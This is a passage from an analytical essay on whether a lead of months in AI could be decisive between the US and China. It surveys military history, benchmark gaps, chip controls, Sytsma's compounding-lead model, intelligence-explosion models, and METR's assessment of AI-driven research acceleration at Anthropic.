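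He listed better command and control first and rated it above everything else combined. The side that had it would combine data from satellites, spy drones and other sensors into a live picture of the battlefield and act on it almost instantly. Its enemy would be firing missiles at places its troops had already left. He also described rifles that aim themselves, robot submarines, and rockets that could land drones or soldiers anywhere on Earth with at most twenty minutes' warning. A swarm of a thousand small exploding drones would cost about as much as one tank, even at $10,000 per drone.

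He was right about the drones, which arrived well before 2040 and at less than a tenth of the price he gave. But both sides in Ukraine have them, so that war isn't evidence of what happens when only one side does. Most of the list consists of machines that a country would have to build in large numbers. Command and control is a partial exception, because better software could make satellites and radars that a country already owns more useful. A short lead would probably help there first.

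Kokotajlo also warned that a nuclear power could mistake rockets full of drones for a nuclear strike. He suggested sending them only against countries without nuclear weapons, or launching them one at a time. But launching one every 15 minutes would lose much of the surprise that made the rockets attractive.

One reader asked about Vietnam and Afghanistan, where leads of perhaps more than 20 years had not brought victory. Kokotajlo replied that those wars were mainly about winning people's loyalty, and that the insurgents had help from a superpower, so they weren't behind in every technology that mattered. He also thought that a 20-year lead gave a much bigger advantage in modern times than in 1500. The same lead in years can therefore give different advantages. A gap of 25 years decided a desert tank war in 1991, but it might matter more or less in a war of drones and submarines around Taiwan.

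### Can an army outthink its enemy?

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a perfect intelligence could easily defeat a strong opponent. Armies learn to be unpredictable by using what game theorists call a mixed strategy, choosing among several options at random so that the enemy cannot exploit a pattern.

Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads, and the defender can guard only one. An attack succeeds 80% of the time on the open road and 20% on the guarded one. If the defender chooses by a coin toss that the attacker cannot see, the attacker succeeds half the time, however clever he is. Fearon's example of the general with a coin relies on the same idea.

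The example also shows the limits of Weisiger's argument. Unpredictability protects an army against an enemy who is better at guessing, but much less against one with better weapons or better sensors. If new weapons raise the attacker's chances to 95% on the open road and 70% on the guarded one, he now succeeds 82.5% of the time, even though the coin toss is as random as before. If he has sensors that reveal where the defenders went, he can take the open road every time.

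Weisiger also argues that AI would not make physical defences easy to break through. Modern firepower destroys troops who bunch together, so armies spread out, hide, combine different kinds of forces and give up ground when they have to. AI might find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but the losses would still be heavy. He also expects the first military AGIs to have blind spots, which a motivated enemy would look for. If the attacker's new machines worked well, the defender would make them its main target, and the attacker would have to keep replacing them. AI could also help the defender by making it even more dangerous to approach a well-supplied position.

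Weisiger's historical cases mostly involve smaller gaps than those Aschenbrenner and Amodei have in mind. When Germany conquered France in 1940, the two sides had broadly comparable weapons. Weisiger uses the campaign to show that even brilliant plans are gambles, since the French and British might have spotted the main attack in time and cut it off. But we can learn little from it about how an army with weapons from 1965 would have fared in 1940. Ukraine and Russia have also fought with roughly similar technology, and each has quickly found ways to counter the other's innovations. If one side had been 20 years ahead, the other might not have understood the technology it was trying to counter.

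Weisiger's cases with large gaps are Iraq and Afghanistan, where the stronger side quickly won the conventional fighting. He expects AI to widen the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones, but thinks an advanced military without AGI would suffer much less, partly because simpler AI would already provide many of the benefits of speed. That is plausible for an opponent a few months behind, which would have powerful AI of its own. It is hard to say whether it would hold for an opponent decades behind in weapons, and his examples can't settle the question.

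His argument is stronger on politics, since military power did not get the United States the government it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. AI propaganda might not help, because people would probably resist harder if they suspected that a message came from an enemy's machine. Even the model victory of 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years, and RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) criticises the United States for ending the war haphazardly.

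Kokotajlo expected that an occupier with a 20-year technological lead could make insurgency impossible by using cameras to track everything that moves in the important parts of the country. No army has tried this at the scale of China, and the occupier would first have to install the cameras.

### Against a competent great power

Great powers have not fought each other in a full-scale war with modern weapons, so history gives only a rough idea of the gap needed. A four-year lead in a single weapon, the atomic bomb, didn't allow the United States to dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A lead of 20 to 30 years in most equipment helped bring victory over Iraq with few losses, but the Iraqis were also outnumbered, poorly led and prone to serious mistakes.

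A competent great power would probably be harder to beat than Iraq was. A cautious guess is that the leader would need a technological gap at least as large as in the Gulf War, covering sensors, weapons, communications and air defence all at once. It would also need trained forces with thousands of the new weapons, and enough time to use them before the rival adapted. If weapons research ran at ten times its ordinary pace, this would mean a lead of at least two or three years, and the rival's nuclear weapons would remain a separate problem.

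To be decisive, a lead of a few months would have to produce a different kind of weapon, one that works even against a defender who makes few mistakes and that the leader can build in large numbers almost immediately. The United States could not build atomic bombs that quickly. It had about 300 by the middle of 1950, nearly a year after the Soviet Union had tested its own.

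## How long is the American lead over China, and would it last?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best public Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, although a few put the gap at weeks. American companies have kept this lead with far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. The lead could grow or shrink once AI does most of the research.

### What the tests show

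Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and the top Chinese models about 145, a gap of seven to eight months at that pace. Each score is uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of those Chinese models, had a likely range of 141 to 147, and that six-point spread equals about five months of progress.

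The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put the gap at about eight months. CAISI gives AI models the same tests and estimates both the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question. The tests covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighted equally. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own published results suggested a gap of only two months.

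In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline and cited a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who wrote that China had caught up. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

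A week later, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the strongest American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models became able to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. The testers did not estimate the gap in months. Shortly before, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind at hacking. According to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), the figure had been six to ten months through most of 2025,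 and the gap was longer on extended attacks than on narrow tasks.

Other estimates are given as percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in July, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October. Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence also found that China appeared to be erasing the American lead in 2026. These percentages are hard to convert into months, and they shrink automatically as both sides approach full marks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, a gap of only six points even though DeepSeek made two and a half times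 as many mistakes.

The trend may have reversed since then. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### Why the estimates differ

Public benchmarks understate the lead, because companies can train on similar questions or choose which results to publish. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models are four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. CAISI saw the same pattern. On its private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

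Several of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly corresponds to comparing China with America. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Anthropic notes that Chinese companies have begun keeping their best models private. The open-weight gap could therefore overstate how far behind China is.

The gap in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would have equaled nearly seven months. The best models were probably improving faster in 2026, so the most likely explanation for the difference is the effect that Kokotajlo described in 2021.

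Benchmarks may miss differences that matter in practical use. In an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant cited a published index to argue that the gap was under two months. Another replied that anyone who used Kimi and Anthropic's Opus for real programming would notice a massive difference, but admitted that this was based on impressions.

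CAISI's comparison also leaves out unreleased models, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. If American companies used a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies for one month, a public gap of seven months would correspond to a real gap of ten. If Chinese companies waited longer than American ones, the real gap would be shorter than the public one.

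### How China could catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to learn from what others have published or shown to be possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored between o1-mini and o1, the two models OpenAI had released that autumn and winter. DeepSeek then published its method, so others could use it too.

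*Distillation* means training a model on another model's outputs, such as a leading American model's answers to millions of questions. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and quotes a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" on which China's AI companies depend. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi's weak hacking results fit the accusation. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a company that copied their answers may have obtained few examples of hacking.

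Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique and that Washington is treating it as theft for political reasons. Either way, distillation can only help a company catch up with models it can query. If an American company kept its best automated researchers for internal use, Chinese companies couldn't distil them, and the American lead could grow when it mattered most.

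That protection would fail if someone stole the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Aschenbrenner says in *Situational Awareness* that stolen weights would let China start its own intelligence explosion, so he wants American AI companies to become far more secure.

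But China would also need chips to run a stolen automated researcher. With a tenth of America's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. The American models would keep improving after the theft, so China would have to steal again or keep up on its own.

Chinese companies already get around American export controls on chips. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. President Trump has also approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, though Beijing had not yet cleared the imports when Egypt Independent reported on them.

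### What more chips could do for the lead

The American lead could grow if computing power matters more as AI takes over research. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and would also limit how many automated researchers it could use. Anthropic therefore argues that an advantage in chips compounds into an advantage in algorithms and then into a durable lead.

It cites an analysis of company plans which estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures compare two companies rather than two countries. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, as well as China's supply from Huawei's domestic competitors and from the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

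A second study that Anthropic cites estimates that if America tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The ratio is presumably lower now, because the controls still have the gaps described above. Anthropic has an interest in this question because it competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for stricter controls.

If the United States could run 1.1 million automated researchers and China could run 100,000 equally good ones, the United States would surely make faster progress, though probably not 11 times faster.

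So far, extra computing power has given American developers a surprisingly short lead. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 16 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot released its model three months later, and it scored five points lower, the equivalent of about four months of progress. xAI's Grok 4 used over 100 times as much computing power as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only two points higher. The estimates for the American models are speculative, but the differences in computing power are too large for modest errors to explain.

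Anthropic says Chinese companies have made up the difference with distillation and restricted chips. If so, closing both routes could lengthen the lead considerably, as Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months assumes. Chinese companies may also have become good at working with less. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, gives the example of the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks, the model was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there depends on price as well as quality, so this doesn't prove that Chinese chips can produce a model equal to the best. Gul also points out that dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, so China could still compete if one or two failed.

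In January 2026, officials from the Chinese AI companies Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed the chip controls. One analyst suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy more Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). Chinese companies also have less money than American ones, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists limited capital alongside export controls as a constraint on them.

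### When a temporary lead compounds

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, offers a mathematical model of when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would feed on itself. Two rival blocs compete, and the leader starts with a temporary advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The model then follows three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Leaving out the temporary advantage, the equations are roughly:

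- change in technology gap = (self-feedback × technology gap) + (learning from use × deployment gap)
- change in deployment gap = (uptake × technology gap) − (catch-up × deployment gap) − (a penalty if deployment outruns hardware)
- change in hardware gap = (reinvestment × income gap) − (catch-up × hardware gap)

Better technology, wider use and more capital raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

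The most important number is the self-feedback. If it is negative, the follower tends to catch up. At −0.14 a year, the technology gap would halve every five years if nothing else affected it. If the self-feedback is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, and the gap grows by itself. At 0.5 a year, the gap would double about every 17 months.

A lead can also compound when the self-feedback is negative, meaning that the technology and deployment gaps would each close on their own. With plenty of hardware, the lead compounds if the rate of learning from use times the rate of uptake exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps close. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps close at a rate of 0.25, learning is 0.05 and uptake is 0.1. The lead fades because 0.005 is less than 0.0625. In another, both gaps close at 0.2, but learning and uptake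 are both 0.9. The lead grows because 0.81 is more than 0.04, even though technology spreads quickly to the follower. When hardware is scarce, the leader can still extend its lead by spending its extra income on chips and data centres.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of them and slowly in the other half.

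| Length of temporary advantage | Investment | Runs in which the gap tends to close | Runs reaching a 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |
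| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer lead makes an extreme result more likely but hardly affects whether the gap tends to close. Even a three-month lead produces a 100-fold income gap in around two-fifths of the runs, which seems to strongly support the idea that a short lead can be decisive.

However, the result depends heavily on how Sytsma chose the self-feedback. He drew it evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had a positive value, and in this model a positive value always makes the gap grow. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had positive self-feedback. Roughly 78% of the runs with positive self-feedback reached that gap, against about 5% of the rest. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how likely such a gap is in reality, unless there are independent reasons to think that self-feedback would be positive.

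The upper limit of 0.50 is largely a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader instead of spreading to the follower. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.21.

The simulated leads also took a long time to become overwhelming. In the runs with positive self-feedback, the leader needed about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold income gap. The follower could respond in the meantime, so Sytsma tested a policy in which it started trying to restrict the leader's chips, hardware investment and AI progress once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without positive self-feedback but only 12% of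 the cases with it, and acting earlier worked better.

The model keeps its rates constant for 20 years and leaves out alliances. Sytsma acknowledges that if the follower caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. He does not claim that the richer bloc could defeat or coerce the poorer one.

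## How fast would AI have to improve itself for months to matter?

In late 2026, one leading American company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. At that pace, a six-month lead is worth about a year of ordinary progress. To open a gap like the one in the Gulf War within six months, AI would have to speed up its own development again and again, until progress ran at least around 40 times its normal pace.

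### The feedback loop

AI companies improve their models by thinking of ideas, writing code to test them, running experiments and training a new model with whatever worked. AI already does part of this. As it does more, the next model arrives sooner or is better, and then helps to build the one after that. More efficient software also lets a company run more copies of an AI on the same chips, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers it can run.

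But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Ord (2026) mentions in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of what a computer chip can do, has taken more and more labour to keep going. Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its software and so has twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the researchers will finish it in three-quarters of the time, but if it takes three times as much work, they will need 50% longer.

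Economists summarise this in a *returns parameter*, *r*. The research group Forethought defines *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If *r* is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. If *r* is below 1, the AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so the explosion dies down.

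In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. The table shows how much difference the value of *r* makes if the first doubling takes four months and the number of chips stays the same.

| *r* | Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
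|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.6 times | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.9 times | 16 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 20 months |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times | 33 years |

At the middle estimate, five doublings take only four months less than they would at a steady pace. An *r* just above 1 eventually produces an explosion, but a lead of a few months could end before progress had sped up much.

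Davidson and Houlden also expected AI progress to speed up suddenly when AI became able to do all the research, before *r* had any effect. They thought there was about a 60% chance that an explosion driven by software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into that time.

Ord describes the usual models with a growth equation:

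rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is how efficient the AI is and *k* is a constant. This *r* is not the same number as Forethought's, but its threshold is also 1. The exponent *r* equals 1 + λ − β, so it is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. λ measures how much extra researchers help (less than proportionally if they duplicate each other's work), and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

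In this equation, an exponent above 1 makes *A* reach infinity on a definite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this, since some limit would prevent it. He also notes that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because *A* measures efficiency. The AIs could also become more intelligent, so the real process might go faster than in the model.

### How long each round takes

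The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to build a better AI before that AI can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the *generation time*. He proves that if generation time never falls below some minimum, AI capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much the AI improves in each round.

A 1985 calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates the effect of shorter rounds. In it, AIs working as researchers double the speed of computer chips in two years. On the faster chips they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years they would be infinitely fast. The calculation works only because the rounds shrink towards zero, and real rounds can't, because chip factories take time to retool.

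A round of self-improvement can take seconds if the AI only rewrites a model's scaffold, the instructions and tools around it. But Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

Generation time also determines how much a company can do with its lead. According to *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong (gw, 2026), outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. A company with a six-month lead is two generations ahead if each generation takes three months, and 13 generations ahead if each takes two weeks. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, the leader's AI would be four times as capable as its rival's in the first case and over 8,000 times in the second.

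### Two developers, six months apart

If two developers are on exactly the same path, six months apart, the size of the gap between their AIs depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable. In both cases, the follower reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, unless somebody stops the follower.

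Now suppose that capability doubles every month for a year and then hits a ceiling. The table counts months from the leader's start.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 times |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 64 times |
| 15 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 times |
| 18 | 4,096 | 4,096 | none |

The leader has its full advantage for only six months, and most of it is gone three months later. A higher ceiling would keep the follower behind for longer.

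Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. At first, AI would take over more and more of the research and the pace would rise. In the two-developer example, the leader's advantage would then grow, because the leader would double its capability faster than the follower. Once AI does all the research and generation time can't fall further, the doublings would become regular and the advantage would hold steady, as it does between months 6 and 12. Finally, progress would level off and the follower would catch up.

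AI self-improvement could hit a ceiling well short of perfect intelligence. Ord's examples include the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. If a leader ran out of useful data after six months of very fast progress, its rivals would soon catch up.

A figure like "64 times as capable" also depends on the scale, which makes it harder to interpret than a six-month lead. Chess programs have gained a roughly steady number of points a year on the Elo scale that ranks players, while their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so an AI that is 64 times as capable on some index might be 64 times as useful to a military commander, or only slightly more useful.

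### Would chips be the bottleneck?

The most common objection to a software-driven explosion is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that used to serve a thousand people would spend much of their time waiting for results.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

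software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With the same chips, ten times as much labour makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 13 times as fast. To reach 41 times, a company would need about 860 times as much labour. The formula may even be too generous, because it implies that enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If some experiments have to run for a month on a large cluster, adding researchers beyond some point would not speed up progress.

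This could decide whether there is an explosion at all. In the simple model behind the first table, doubling the number of AI researchers doubled the pace of research. With Greenblatt's formula and a fixed number of chips, it raises the pace by only 46%. At the middle estimate of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 22% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time, unless that estimate already allows for scarce chips.

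People who expect an explosion reply that AI can make better use of the chips. If a discovery halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models. Good researchers also waste fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, notice mistakes early and learn what they can from small models. A superhuman AI might be much better at this than any person. And companies keep buying chips, so the number wouldn't be fixed.

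The reply is convincing for modest speed-ups but mostly guesswork for very large ones, since nobody has observed a research group gain 860 times as much labour with the same equipment. Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods that work well in small models fail in large ones, and a company has to run the large experiment to find out which ones.

### The evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team reviewed internal test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

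They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic had been improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. They were confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The central figure is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the finding.

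If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress in AI comes partly from extra computing power, which was growing no faster than before, so the company's methods had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Those improvements depend on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times.

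Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at a very uncertain figure of ten, which would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, derives a lower bound differently, from Anthropic's code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. If the code is as good as before and no wordier, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. This is consistent with Cotra's figure of ten but doesn't confirm it.

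METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent AI R&D from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*. This is mild evidence that *r* is above 1. But Ord warns that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from a limited stretch of data without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because returns that look good now may worsen later.

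Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra summarises as twice the fastest sustained pace before AI was contributing much. Cotra thinks METR's report shows the company has crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed a related early-warning threshold.

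### Other explanations for the speed-up

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the pseudonymous writer began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may simply have had a breakthrough that OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, the best models overall should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they don't seem to be.

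Public data clearly show the first of these changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and this speedup began long before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In nostalgebraist's view, the doubling at Anthropic was a single step up, and there is no reason to expect another soon. METR claims that AI causes most of the *current* acceleration, which would answer this objection, but the evidence for that claim is not public.

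Tadepalli accepts the speed-up but attributes less of it to AI. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments too. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is separate from computing power for research.

Whether Tadepalli is right matters a lot for a race between countries. A software-only intelligence explosion could happen in any country with a good enough model. If each round of improvement also requires more chips, the United States would gain more from automated research than China, but the supply of chips would limit how fast the explosion could go.

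### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In November 2026, OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (here, OpenAI's own code) after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

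This does not mean that AI progress is running seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that gap would be more than a year and a half of progress.

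The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR published a note on 5 December about why OpenAI's loss had broken its earlier trend while two broad measures of capability had stayed on theirs. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

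The fall in loss could also have an ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The change in February roughly coincided with a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president had described as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then catch up quickly with computing power it already had. If so, the steep line reflects a backlog of delayed gains and should flatten before long. The data cover less than a year since the change, too little to tell a backlog from a lasting acceleration.

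Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

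Then, at the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if things changed quickly in the autumn, or if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely for any help from AI. The October report is the better evidence because the later remark has no figures behind it. The report also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve noticeably faster.

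### The revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. The speedup also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

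All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

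Extending the recent trend in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of work that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when it includes only the simulated futures in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026.

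Several methods reach similar dates, but they are not fully independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. The forecasters also say that METR's report influenced them more than anything else. If nostalgebraist is right about that report, most of the forecasters' revision is a mistake. If the true speed-up is nearer the 1.4 that METR found when it included other companies' models, their previous, slower forecasts would look better.

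### How far this is from what a lead of months needs

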